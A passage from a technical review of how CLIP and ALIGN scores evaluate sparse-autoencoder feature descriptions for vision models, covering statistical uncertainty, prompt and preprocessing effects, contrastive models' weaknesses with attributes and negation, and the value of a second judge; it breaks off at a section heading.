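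The interval is wide because there are only five features and their gaps vary a lot. With 100 features and the same variation, it would be about ±0.004, and with 5,000 features about ±0.0006. These intervals may be too narrow if the SAE has many near-duplicate features, since ten features for railways provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

### When is a difference large enough to matter?

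With thousands of features, very small differences become statistically significant. Suppose two explainers describe the same 5,000 features, and the second scores 0.001 higher on average. If the per-feature differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, the 95% interval runs from about 0.0004 to 0.0016. It excludes zero, so the second explainer very probably scores higher on features like these.

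A difference between scores may be too small to matter. For example, a difference of 0.001 is about 2% of the score gap between real and random images in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment. This concern arises in practice because the scores of Ferrando and colleagues' methods of describing features differ by less than 0.01.

A researcher can interpret a score by measuring how much a known mistake lowers it. They can take descriptions that people have confirmed, replace some with slightly wrong ones, such as "road" for "train tracks", and score the original and altered descriptions on the same images. If the mistake lowers the score by 0.02 on average, an explainer that avoids it on one feature in twenty will raise its average score by 0.001. That gain could be worthwhile, but an explainer could also gain 0.001 by wording every description in a way that CLIP scores slightly higher, without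 correcting any mistakes. Because the average is the same in both cases, a study should also show how the differences are spread across features.

Scores should also be compared only between similar kinds of text. *FINEMATCH* (2024) is a collection of image captions for testing whether models can spot errors in them. Its captions have average CLIP scores between 0.30 and 0.35, well above the 0.236 of Zhang and colleagues' descriptions, even though some of the *FINEMATCH* captions contain errors.

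## How far do prompt and preprocessing choices move the score?

The three methods that Ferrando and colleagues compared differ by at most 0.008 in cosine similarity when the images are highlighted the same way. Several routine choices could move a score by more than that. Neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues varied the template around a description or scored the same descriptions on both masked and whole images, so how much those two choices change the scores of SAE descriptions has to be inferred from image classification, captioning and arithmetic.

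Some choices, such as the template or a centre crop, change the score but not the description, so any difference in the score comes from the measurement. Others, such as the explainer's prompt, change the description itself, so a higher score may reflect a better description.

### The wording around a description

CLIP's training texts were rarely a single word, so a bare label is an unusual input. Radford and colleagues found that writing "A photo of a" before each label raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and that averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. Hessel and colleagues put "A photo depicts" before every caption, which slightly improved their metric's agreement with human ratings. In both cases the template helped CLIP rank texts or images, but it did not necessarily raise the cosines themselves.

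A template probably shifts most texts in a similar direction, so real and control scores should move together, and the gap between them should change less than the scores themselves. But a template written for objects could make colour descriptions look worse than they are, because a phrase like "a photo of a blue" is ungrammatical. Templates have an additional use with ALIGN because they bring short descriptions like "train tracks" up to the minimum length of its training texts.

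Averaging over templates can raise scores, just as normalising an average of image vectors does. Suppose a researcher encodes a description in five templates, and every pair of resulting vectors has a cosine of 0.9. Normalising their average, which is the usual practice, turns a score of 0.236 into 0.246 and a control score of 0.182 into 0.190. The gap between the two scores grows by 4%, although the judge is no better at telling the images apart.

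Even a faithful rewording has room to move a score. Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, the documentation for a software version of the metric, compares a headline about a chef's death with a sentence reporting the same event. Their cosine is 0.914. The sentence's vector therefore has a part of length 0.914 along the headline's vector and a part of length 0.41 at right angles to it. If an image has a cosine of 0.240 with the headline, its cosine with the sentence is

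0.914 × 0.240 + 0.41 × c

where c is the image's cosine with the right-angled part. The result is 0.219 if c is 0 and 0.260 if c is 0.1. Over thousands of features, such shifts would partly cancel, unless one explainer consistently writes in a style that the judge favours.

Phrases such as "this feature activates on" describe nothing visible and seldom occur in captions, so they probably lower the score, though by an unknown amount. They should have little effect on a comparison between explainers if every description begins with the same phrase, but they could seriously distort it if only one explainer uses the phrase.

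A control experiment by Ferrando and colleagues suggests how much the text can affect the score when accuracy plays no part. They took 1,000 features of Gemma 3's image encoder and produced descriptions by steering with either random directions or the directions of other, randomly chosen features. Neither set of descriptions should fit the original features, and both did slightly worse than chance on a separate test. Their CLIP scores still differed by 0.018, with 0.179 for random directions and 0.161 for other features' directions. Genuine steering scored 0.186, only 0.007 above random directions. Perhaps random directions lead to vaguer descriptions that fit most photographs a little. The two sets differ in content as well as style, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of wording.

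### Shortening and the length limit

Having a language model shorten a description removes filler, but it can also change the meaning. One worked example in the shortening prompt that Zhang and colleagues used reduces a description that mentions "Honda vehicles or the Honda logo" to "Honda vehicles". The short version is less accurate for a feature that also responds to the logo on a shop sign, but it may still score higher if all five top-activating images show cars.

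Long descriptions can also exceed CLIP's input limit. According to Lightning AI, the limit is 77 tokens, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The shortening prompt includes a 73-word description of a feature that responds to the letters "ORD" on a billboard. Punctuation and the markers that CLIP adds at each end put this description over the limit, so a program would have to cut or reject it. Cutting it does little harm because the letters appear early, but cutting would do more harm if the explainer reasoned first and named the concept last.

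Lightning AI also lists a version of CLIP that accepts 248 tokens. Switching to it solves the length problem but changes the scoring model, so its scores need their own control. Single sentences like those of Ferrando and colleagues fit easily within the normal limit.

### Whole images, masks and crops

A scoring model given the whole photograph tends to give a high score to a description of its main subject, whether or not the feature responds to that subject. Ferrando and colleagues show a feature whose top-activating images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of thin, intertwined branches with small berries. If the feature responds to branches and all five top-activating images contain a bird, scoring on whole images could well give the wrong description the higher score.

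Masking removes the bird but leaves an image that looks unlike the photographs CLIP was trained on. Ferrando and colleagues told their explainer to ignore the pixelated look of masked images, but CLIP can't be given such an instruction, so the masking itself may affect the score.

Strange images can receive ordinary scores. In another example from Lightning AI, an image of random coloured pixels scores 24.4 against "a photo of a cat". This is higher than the average of 23.6 that Zhang and colleagues report for real descriptions, although the two figures come from different versions of CLIP. CLIP also gives two different noise images almost the same vector, with a cosine of 0.995. Images that are nearly all black might also get similar vectors, which would depend more on the blackness than on the visible patches. Right and wrong descriptions would then score more alike. This is a guess, because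 random noise is different from a masked photograph.

The effect of a mask should also depend on the model under study. Gemma 3's encoder produces a 64 by 64 grid of tokens per image (4,096 in total), while InternVL3's produces a 16 by 16 grid (256). CLIP ViT-L/14 divides its input into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. If the masks follow the token grids, one active position fills a whole CLIP patch for InternVL3 but only a sixteenth of a patch for Gemma 3. The masked image for a Gemma 3 feature with scattered activity would then show specks on a black background. This is another reason not to compare CLIP scores between the two models.

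Cropping to the active region avoids the black area and keeps the image closer to a normal photograph, but it leaves fewer pixels. On LLaVA's 24 by 24 grid, one patch of a photograph 640 pixels wide is about 27 pixels wide, and the judge's preprocessing would have to enlarge it about eight times. A crop around several scattered patches also includes most of the background that the researcher wanted to remove. A crop is probably the safer choice for large, compact regions, but neither method is clearly better for small or scattered ones.

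A heatmap overlay is a poor choice for images shown to the judge, because CLIP would encode the tint as part of the picture. This could raise the scores of descriptions that mention the tint's color. Ferrando and colleagues used green overlays and Shabalin and colleagues used blue ones, but only to show the explainer where a feature was active, and an explainer can follow an instruction to ignore the tint.

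### Resizing and normalisation

CLIP's standard preprocessing scales the shorter side of an image to 224 pixels and keeps the central square. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels loses an eighth of its width on each side. If the model under study squeezes the entire photograph into a square, its features can respond to things at the edges that are cropped out of the judge's input. This tends to lower the scores of correct descriptions of borders, watermarks and objects at the side. If the image is also masked, cropping can leave the judge with a completely black image. Padding the photograph to a square avoids the loss but adds bars along two sides.

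The last step before encoding is normalisation, in which CLIP's preprocessing subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. Setting the inactive pixels to zero before this step makes them black, while setting them to zero afterwards makes them CLIP's average colour, a brownish grey. "Zeroed out the inactive patches" could describe either method. Other judges use their own image sizes and constants, so running SigLIP or ALIGN with CLIP's preprocessing distorts their input.

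### The number of images, the dataset and the checkpoint

Raising k, the number of top-activating images, makes the average less sensitive to one odd image but also adds images on which the feature is less active. Scores should therefore fall faster for rare or narrow features than for common ones as k rises. If a feature is active on only three images in the dataset, a program that always uses five will add two on which it is inactive. With a mask that keeps only active patches, those two images are entirely black. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ferrando and colleagues tested how the score changes with k.

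A larger dataset has the opposite effect, because the top five of 50,000 images are usually more extreme examples than the top five of 5,000. Ferrando and colleagues varied the size of the image set that supplied the explainer's examples. As the set grew, the descriptions improved on the CLIP score and on their other measures, with smaller gains beyond about 15,000 images. They kept the scoring images fixed, so the improvement came from the descriptions. Changing the size of the scoring set could have a separate effect.

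The dataset's content also matters. ImageNet has many photographs of animals, so the best available examples for a feature about road signs may show animals standing near road signs.

The checkpoint, meaning the model's trained weights, changes the typical level of both real and control scores. It also determines how many patches the judge divides the image into. ViT-B/32 uses 49 and ViT-L/14 uses 256, so small active regions are more likely to affect the larger model's score. Lightning AI's software uses ViT-L/14 by default, so someone who tried to replicate Zhang and colleagues' ViT-B/32 scores without changing this setting would be using a different judge.

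### Choices that change the description

The clearest measured effect of image preparation on SAE descriptions comes from changing the images given to the explainer. Ferrando and colleagues compared masked images with whole images plus a heatmap, using two methods on three SAEs. Masks led to higher CLIP scores in all six comparisons. On InternVL3, descriptions based only on top-activating images scored 0.199 with masks and 0.187 with heatmaps. This 0.012 difference is larger than any difference between the methods.

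Another test gave the opposite result in all six comparisons. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures from each description, then checked how often these activated the feature more than random photographs did. For the same InternVL3 descriptions, the figures were 76.8% with masks and 77.5% with heatmaps. The difference was much larger on Gemma 3's middle layer, with 72.3% for masks and 79.1% for heatmaps.

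One explanation is that the CLIP judge also received masked images, as the paper's text states. Descriptions of the visible fragments would then match those images well, even if they missed the wider concept. Scoring both sets of descriptions on whole images would test this. The advantage of masks should shrink or disappear if this explanation is right.

Heatmaps have their own weakness because they leave the surroundings visible. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 InternVL3 features whose descriptions from steering and from top-activating images had very different overlap scores. Among these, 125 features that steering had described as backgrounds were described as an animal when heatmaps were used, compared with only 19 when masks were used.

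The explainer's own tendencies can also affect the description. Given a blank image and no steering, the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a white space, but the 27-billion-parameter version, which served as the main explainer, described a bird in flight.

In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) studied such choices more systematically. They trained SAEs on computer-generated faces, microscope images of tumour tissue and satellite images, and varied what the explainer, GPT-4.1, received. To test each description, they had GPT-4.1 use it to predict which of up to 200 new images activated the feature, rather than computing a CLIP score. The table gives the F1 score in per cent, which accounts for both missed images and false alarms. Guessing would give about 50.

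| Change in what the explainer received | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 example to 24 | 48.2 → 60.9 | 64.3 → 68.1 | 63.4 → 69.7 |
| From two image grids to separate images | 59.9 → 56.1 | 67.9 → 69.6 | 69.4 → 71.1 |
| From the most active images to the best wider range | 64.1 → 65.0 | 63.6 → 69.9 | 65.0 → 71.2 |
| From no inactive images to random ones | 62.0 → 65.9 | 67.8 → 68.4 | 67.3 → 69.6 |

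More examples helped on all three datasets, but the best layout varied by dataset. Meissen and colleagues suggest that grids suit the faces because the faces are aligned and easy to compare. They estimate that differences below 0.6 points for faces, 0.9 for tissue and 0.5 for satellite images could be due to chance, so the benefit of inactive images for tissue is uncertain.

The third row matters most for CLIP scores. Relying on the most active images is standard practice, but here it lowered the score by about six points on the tissue and satellite images. One tissue feature represented pale staining but may respond most strongly to empty slides, which are extremely pale. An explainer that received only those slides could easily miss the concept. The CLIP score has the same problem, because CLIP would compare even a correct description with images of empty slides.

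### How much pipeline choices matter for language models

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much a whole set of choices moves automatic scores. Their study concerns SAEs for language models, and all its scores come from a language model acting as judge. They varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the phrasing of the explanation on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They then compared the resulting variation with the differences between three types of SAE.

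Their main measure of stability is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

Suppose CLIP scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 between features, and each feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.01 across templates. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is then 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.0001) = 0.8. An ICC near zero means that a feature's score under one setting barely helps predict its score under another. The table gives results for two of the four metrics, simulation and detection. In simulation, the judge predicts how active a feature is on each token, and in detection it predicts which passages activate the feature.

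| What varied | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Together, the four choices accounted for more variance than the type of SAE on every metric. Comparing four sources with one favours that result, but a single choice often accounted for more variance than the type of SAE. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Some of the variation between text collections may be real, since a feature can be specific to one kind of text, but that can't explain the variation between random draws from the same collection.

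Average scores often stayed fairly steady while the ranking of features changed. On three of the four metrics, the ten best features under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as would be expected by chance, or less. Similar explanations did not always receive similar scores either. A researcher who uses CLIP scores to pick well-described features should therefore check whether the ranking is stable, as well as the average.

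Two of these results may not carry over to CLIP. Choosing the top five images from a fixed dataset involves no random draw, although replacing the dataset has an effect comparable to a new draw. Paraphrasing had little effect on language models' scores on these two metrics, but on a third, fuzzing, the ICC was only about 0.25, so CLIP's tolerance of rewording needs to be tested separately.

### An experiment that would measure the effects

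The missing experiment is cheap. A researcher could take 500 features, with enough colours, textures, objects and scenes to analyse each type separately, and keep their descriptions fixed. The scores would then come from every combination of these settings:

- the bare description, one template, an average over templates, and a full sentence about what the feature activates on
- the whole image, a crop, a black mask and a grey mask
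- 1, 5 and 20 images per feature
- CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14

This gives 96 conditions but only 80,000 image encodings for the real scores, because changing the text or k doesn't require encoding an image again. Each condition needs its own control with mismatched images. For masked conditions, the control images should use masks from the feature's real images, so that masking alone doesn't create a gap between the real and control scores.

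The results should include the average shift in the score, the shift in the gap, and the ICC or rank correlation across features. A setting that adds 0.02 to every score is harmless once readers know about it, but reordering the features or reversing the ranking of two explainers is a problem even when disclosed.

Adding the test with known mistakes would show which setting most reliably scores the right description above the altered one. That setting is the best, even if its scores are lower overall. A separate experiment could vary the explainer's prompt and images while keeping the scoring fixed. Changing the explainer's inputs and the scoring together would create the same ambiguity as in the comparison of masks and heatmaps.

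### What a paper needs to report

The checklist that van der Ben and colleagues propose covers the dataset, the selection of examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. A CLIP or ALIGN score needs more detail:

- the judge's exact checkpoint, the software version, and the resizing, cropping and normalisation
- the exact text that the judge encoded, including any template or shortening, and the treatment of texts over the length limit
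- the image dataset and its size, the ranking rule, k, and whether the explainer used the same images
- the form of the judge's images and, for masks, the activation threshold, the fill colour and the point in preprocessing where masking happens
- the explainer's version, prompt and images
- the choice of features, and the number dropped because they were inactive or had no description
- the scale of the score, a control under identical settings, a confidence interval over features and a measure of stability

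Much of this fits in a configuration file. Authors could also publish the descriptions, the identifiers of the top-activating images, and any masks, so that other researchers can recompute the scores with a different template or judge without rerunning the SAE.

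## Which wrong descriptions can still score well?

A CLIP or ALIGN score depends only on images that activate the feature, so a description can be far too broad and still score well. A description can also score well when it names something that appears in those images but doesn't activate the feature, or when it gets a detail wrong that has little effect on a contrastive model's scores.

### Images that leave the feature inactive

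Suppose a feature responds to striped wings. In a collection of 10,000 photographs, 200 show a bird, 120 of these show a wing clearly, and 40 of those wings are striped. The feature is active on exactly these 40 images. "Bird", "wing" and "striped wing" are true of all 40, but only "striped wing" predicts which images activate the feature. The scores below are invented.

| Description | Images it fits | Share of these that activate the feature | Score on top five | Score on random images | Score on plain-winged birds |
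|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 200 | 20% | 0.245 | 0.170 | 0.244 |
| Wing | 120 | 33% | 0.236 | 0.172 | 0.233 |
| Striped wing | 40 | 100% | 0.241 | 0.171 | 0.222 |

"Bird" has the highest score on the top five images, which is plausible because captions usually name the whole animal. Subtracting the random-image control still leaves "bird" with the largest gap, 0.075 against 0.070 for "striped wing", because random photographs seldom contain birds. The order reverses only when the control consists of images of birds with plain wings, which gives a gap of 0.001 for "bird" and 0.019 for "striped wing". A random sample of photographs will contain very few such images.

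Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe the problem more generally. For each image, let B be 1 if the feature is highly active and 0 if not, and let c be 1 if the description fits and 0 if not. Checking a description against only the most active images then amounts to measuring

recall = (B₁c₁ + B₂c₂ + … + B_N c_N) / (B₁ + B₂ + … + B_N)

which is the share of the active images that the description fits. If B marks the top five images and c is the CLIP cosine instead of 0 or 1, the same formula gives the CLIP score. A CLIP score is therefore a graded version of recall.

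Oikarinen and colleagues show that recall doesn't penalize descriptions that are too broad. Their example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both have a recall of 1, because both match every image that activates the neuron. Precision, the share of matching images that activate the neuron, is 1 for "pet" and only 0.5 for "animal". But precision doesn't penalize descriptions that are too narrow, so "dog" also gets 1. Only a measure that counts both kinds of error, such as the overlap between the active images and the matching images, ranks "pet" above both "animal" and "dog".

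Recall should at least penalise descriptions that are too narrow. "Dog" has a recall of 0.67 because the cat activates the neuron too. Using only the top few images removes much of this protection. If the dogs activate the neuron most and a researcher scores only the top two images, "dog" gets a perfect score. If the top five images of the striped-wing feature all show woodpeckers, "woodpecker" will score well.

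The same researchers tested 18 metrics by making correct labels too narrow, for example by deleting half of them at random, or too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed, including Pearson correlation and the F1 score. Recall failed, and so did the common shortcut of computing correlation on a mixture of top and random inputs. The correlation between activation and CLIP similarity that Choi and Lim computed would pass if it covered a representative set of images, but it would help with the striped-wing feature only if CLIP could distinguish striped wings from plain ones.

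### The wrong part of the picture

Top-activating images often have several things in common, so an explainer can describe the wrong one. Ferrando and colleagues call this contextual bias. For example, their explainer described a branch feature as a perched bird when it used the top images, but as "Flowering tree branch" when it combined them with steering.

The table adds Gemma 3 and the combined method to the earlier count of InternVL3 background features described as animals. It again covers the 300 features in each model whose overlap scores differed most between steering and top images.

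| Method | Gemma 3, masks | Gemma 3, heatmaps | InternVL3, masks | InternVL3, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 23 | 125 | 19 | 125 |
| Top images with steering | 12 | 116 | 13 | 117 |

With heatmaps, about 42% of the descriptions from top images have this problem. (The paper prints 47.7% for Gemma 3, but 125 out of 300 is 41.7%.) The researchers chose the most extreme cases, so this is not the error rate for all features. The count also assumes that the descriptions from steering were right. The high overlap between steering's background descriptions and the active regions supports this assumption but does not prove it for each feature.

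Ferrando and colleagues give no CLIP scores for these 300 features, but another of their results suggests that the score can miss such errors. They kept only features for which steering and top images produced similar descriptions, reasoning that agreement between independent methods is a sign of accuracy. As they raised the required similarity, the descriptions from top images did better on tests with generated images for both models. The CLIP score followed this trend for InternVL3 but not for Gemma 3.

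Masking the judge's images can't expose a wrong description when it refers to the same patches as the right one.

### Two hundred bird features

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two SAE features that are active on nearly the same regions of the same images. One represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. If two features had identical top images and masks, any description would get the same CLIP score for both, so swapping their descriptions would not change either description's score.

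Gu and colleagues separate such features by changing a feature's activation on the patches where it is strongest, then using a decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture. One feature seemed to respond to pale tail feathers, but its example images also fit the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Raising the activation made the tail whiter, which suggested that colour was the cause. But when the researchers ran the altered pictures through the vision model again, features had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

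They also tested whether this extra evidence leads to better descriptions. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote a one-sentence description for each of 200 features of the vision model DINOv3 on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs. It was given the images that activated the feature most strongly, either alone or with altered pictures, images with low activation, or both. The average CLIP score stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 in all four cases.

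Gu and colleagues consider CLIP unreliable for such fine distinctions, so they designed a different test. They picked pairs of new images that look alike overall but activate the feature to very different degrees. Each pair had to be more similar overall than 99% of random pairs, and one image had to activate the feature less than 15% as strongly as the other. GPT-5.6-Terra then received a description and had to predict which image activated the feature more, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing.

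Unlike the CLIP score, this test includes near misses. The description "bird" would not help choose between two similar birds, but "striped wing" could.

| Evidence | CLIP score | Overlap | Accuracy using the description | Accuracy using the images directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active images | 0.204 | 0.240 | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Most active and altered images | 0.202 | 0.234 | 64.7% | 65.4% |
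| Most active and low-activation images | 0.202 | 0.248 | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| All three | 0.202 | 0.232 | 67.1% | 72.9% |

The CLIP score and the accuracy using the description both evaluate text, so they are the columns to compare. The accuracy rises by as much as 4.4 points while the CLIP score falls by 0.002. In the main experiment, which used 1,000 features, accuracy on the same dataset and model rose more, from 66.3% to 74.8%. But in that experiment GPT-5.6-Terra compared the test images directly with example images, so the larger rise is not evidence that the CLIP score missed an equally large improvement in the descriptions.

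The 4.4-point rise is uncertain. With 1,000 pairs in each condition, the difference between two independent accuracies of this size would have a 95% margin of about ±4.2 points. Using the same pairs in every condition should narrow the margin, but taking five pairs from each feature probably widens it. The choice of features also affects accuracy a lot. Accuracy using the most active images directly is 63.4% in this table, but 70.6% in another of their experiments with 200 features from the same dataset and model.

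If the improvement is real, there are two possible reasons the CLIP score did not show it. The better descriptions may fit the top images no more closely than the other descriptions do, and differ only in which other images they exclude. The low-activation images brought the largest improvement, as we would expect if this were true. Alternatively, CLIP may not recognise the relevant details of plumage at all, which is closer to the view of Gu and colleagues. Giving CLIP the paired test, with the image that has the higher cosine similarity to the description counted as its choice, would help decide between these explanations. If CLIP did about as well as GPT-5.6-Terra, the main problem would be that the score leaves out near misses.

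Scoring each description on another feature's images would also help, as a control. Nearly every feature in this dataset concerns birds, so these mismatched pairs might score about 0.20. If they did, the CLIP scores would show little more than that each description fits a bird.

GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the descriptions and also made the predictions, so a correct description counted as a failure whenever the model misjudged the images. It may also understand its own phrasing better than other models or people would. The CLIP comparison covers only NABirds, and birds are a hard case. In the main experiment, descriptions led to accuracies of 59% to 63% on two bird datasets and one car dataset, but 71% to 74% on ImageNet. The CLIP score might respond more to better descriptions of ordinary objects.

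### Attributes, order and number

Contrastive models are poor at matching properties to objects. Each item in *Winoground*, a 2022 test, has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. A model must match both pairs correctly, and CLIP does worse than chance. Some of these failures have other causes. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that *Winoground* items can depend on small or out-of-focus objects.

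In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) built a more controlled test. They generated 80 scenes and edited one thing at a time, such as the colour of a tin, to make 1,776 pairs of images with matching captions. An edit changes only 8% of the pixels on average. A model passes an item if both correct pairings of image and caption have a higher cosine similarity than both incorrect ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. None of the 22 contrastive models they tested beat chance. The table shows four of them, with their results on SugarCrepe, an easier test in which a model chooses between a correct and an altered caption for a single photograph.

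| Model | CompoSET | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.4% | 78.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 5.0% | 79.5% |
| DreamLIP B/16 | 13.7% | 81.5% |
| SigLIP-2 SO400M/14 | 13.9% | 84.3% |
| Chance | 16.7% | 50.0% |

Zhang et al. and Ferrando et al. used the two CLIP versions at the top to score descriptions. The newer SigLIP-2 does better but still fails about six items in seven.

A fixed preference for one caption can produce results below chance. Suppose the picture of a red tin has a cosine of 0.250 with "red tin" and 0.260 with "blue tin", and the picture of a blue tin has cosines of 0.245 and 0.265. The model responds correctly to the change from red to blue, with a lower cosine for "red tin" and a higher one for "blue tin", but it fails the item because "blue tin" has the higher cosine on both pictures. Delisle and Perona conclude from some of the lowest results that the models systematically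 prefer wrong pairings, but a fixed preference for one caption would produce low results too. They found such a preference on another test, where CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right caption for 92.2% of the images where the answer was "on" but only 22.3% of those where it was "under".

A judge model's fixed bias toward some texts is still a serious problem for scoring descriptions. A researcher who compares two descriptions of a feature uses the same images for both, so the description with the more favourable bias can score higher whatever the images show. Averaging over five images doesn't remove the bias because it is present in each cosine.

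The models did best when an edit changed the colour of one object, passing 17.2% to 52.4% of these items. When an edit swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 models passed at most 5.8%. The other model, DreamLIP, passed 18.6%, possibly because its developers trained it on detailed captions. Both colours appear in both captions after a swap, so the model has to match each colour to its object. A contrastive judge might therefore penalise "green head" for a bird with no green on it, but not "black head and white wings" for a bird with a white head and black wings.

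Changes of material were harder, with pass rates of 1.7% to 16.4%. This makes it more likely that the material descriptions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment score well because of the objects and scenes that go with each material. The models also failed most items that involved number, position, and actions or states. So if a feature responds to pairs of birds, the description "three birds" could score as well as the correct one. Surface patterns may be another weak point, since texture descriptions scored low.

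Longer texts make a single wrong detail slightly harder to detect. For most of the models, pass rates were 2 to 3 percentage points lower with captions of about 25 tokens than with captions of about four, even though the edited phrase was the same. A one-sentence description that gets only the colour wrong may therefore lose less of its score than a two-word description with the same mistake.

Special training helps somewhat. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports a 21.9% improvement over CLIP on a test of word order, but only 5.8% on a test of matching attributes to objects. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP ViT-B/32 trained with reordered captions, passed 7.0% of the items in Delisle and Perona's test, compared with 4.4% for the original, but both are far below chance.

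### Descriptions of what is absent

Some features can't be described well without a word like "not" or "except". Gu and colleagues found one in DINOv3 that is more active around a bird than on it. An accurate description might be "everything except the bird", but a judge that ignores "except" will mostly compare the images with "bird".

Contrastive models tend to ignore negating words such as "not". In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) had models choose the right description of an image from four options that said which objects were present or absent. The best result was 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer said what was present, but only 3% of the time when it said what was absent. The models often chose sentences saying an object was absent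 when it was plainly in the picture. A model that ignores "not" would treat "this image does not include a dog" as a good match for a photograph of a dog.

Larger versions of CLIP did no better, and neither did SigLIP or AIMV2, a newer model. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the weakness largely to training data. Captions seldom mention what is absent, and a training batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so the model is seldom trained to distinguish them. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports better retrieval after special training, but finds that many modern models remain near chance on questions involving negation.

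For SAE features, a description with the opposite meaning can therefore score almost as well as the right one. If a feature responds to empty roads, "road without cars" and "road with cars" may get similar scores. "Road with cars" could even score higher if a few of the top images show a parked car.

### What a coarse judge can still catch

A judge can reject "train tracks" as a description of five photographs of dogs without using word order. All 22 models in Delisle and Perona's study chose the correct caption on SugarCrepe 78% to 85% of the time, even though the wrong captions are altered versions of correct ones. Unrelated descriptions should be easier to reject. The 5.4-point gap between real and random images in Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion.

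Vague descriptions may be an exception. Ferrando and colleagues produced vague descriptions by steering with random directions, and these scored almost as well as descriptions from genuine steering. But when the researchers generated images from the descriptions, the average activation was 0.353 for genuine steering and 0.008 for random directions.

Because a CLIP score is coarse, its usefulness depends on which errors the explainer makes. An explainer that receives the top-activating images will seldom name something absent from all of them. It is more likely to give a description that is too broad or to pick the wrong part of the picture, and a CLIP score often misses these errors. Gross errors are more likely with steering because the explainer never receives the top images, so a CLIP score is more informative there.

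A coarse judge can also reveal software bugs. If a bug paired every description with the images of the next feature in the list, the average score should drop to roughly the level of a mismatched control. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the average would fall from 23.6 to about 18, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

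## Does a second judge such as ALIGN make the result more trustworthy?

If CLIP misses some wrong descriptions, scoring them again with another model may catch them. ALIGN is a natural choice because it compares text with images in the same way but learned from different data. However, no published SAE study appears to report both CLIP and ALIGN scores, so the case for ALIGN has to be inferred from other evidence.

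Shabalin and colleagues report neither score in their study of the Flux 1 image generator. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the descriptions, also rated their accuracy from 0 to 1 on images with the activations painted in blue. The researchers instructed it to be very critical and to give vague or general descriptions a low rating. CLIP and ALIGN can't follow such instructions, which is a disadvantage because broad descriptions can score well with them. Gemini's ratings were generally higher for SAE features than for Flux's own neurons, although a few neurons scored exceptionally high.

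The weakness of this design is that Gemini both wrote and judged the descriptions. If it mistook herons for cranes when writing, it would probably repeat the mistake when judging. Scoring the unpainted images with ALIGN would be an easy check. Shabalin and colleagues also warn that their pipeline may pick up on simple characteristics such as colour, and they leave that possibility to future work.

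(The "alignment score" in *Aligned Training* (2026) has nothing to do with ALIGN. It is the dot product of the direction an SAE uses to detect a feature and the direction it uses to rebuild the activation.)

### What agreement rules out

CLIP ViT-B/32 has a coarse grid of patches, its own tokeniser, and training data that began with a list of search queries. Kakao Brain's ALIGN differs in all three. If one explainer scores higher than another under both judges, its lead is probably not a quirk of one checkpoint, tokeniser or dataset. This check would be useful for the methods that Ferrando and colleagues compared, whose CLIP scores are very close.

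Agreement between CLIP and ALIGN is weaker evidence against errors that both make. Both learned by matching web images to their captions, and some of CLIP's faults, such as its weakness with word order, seem to come from that training. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), an extra transformation of the text vectors made the correct caption score notably higher than a reordered one. The text vectors therefore contain information about word order, but the usual comparison with the image makes little use of it. ALIGN relies on the same kind of comparison, so it may well have the same fault.

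Training on web data can also give both judges the same cultural biases. *CuRe* (2025), a paper on how image generators depict different cultures, cites evidence that CLIP models trained on the web collection LAION-2B are biased towards America and Europe. Two judges with this bias could both give too low a score to the correct name of an object from elsewhere.

Nor does a second judge add any images. If both judges receive five photographs of striped wings, "bird" can score well with both.

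A second judge adds less when it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose each judge has to pick the better of two descriptions and is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they are right in 94% of the cases where they agree. If both are wrong 12% of the time, their agreement is right only 86% of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is right 80% of the time, the same as one judge alone. A researcher could estimate how much their errors overlap by giving both judges descriptions with known mistakes.

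### Putting two judges on one scale

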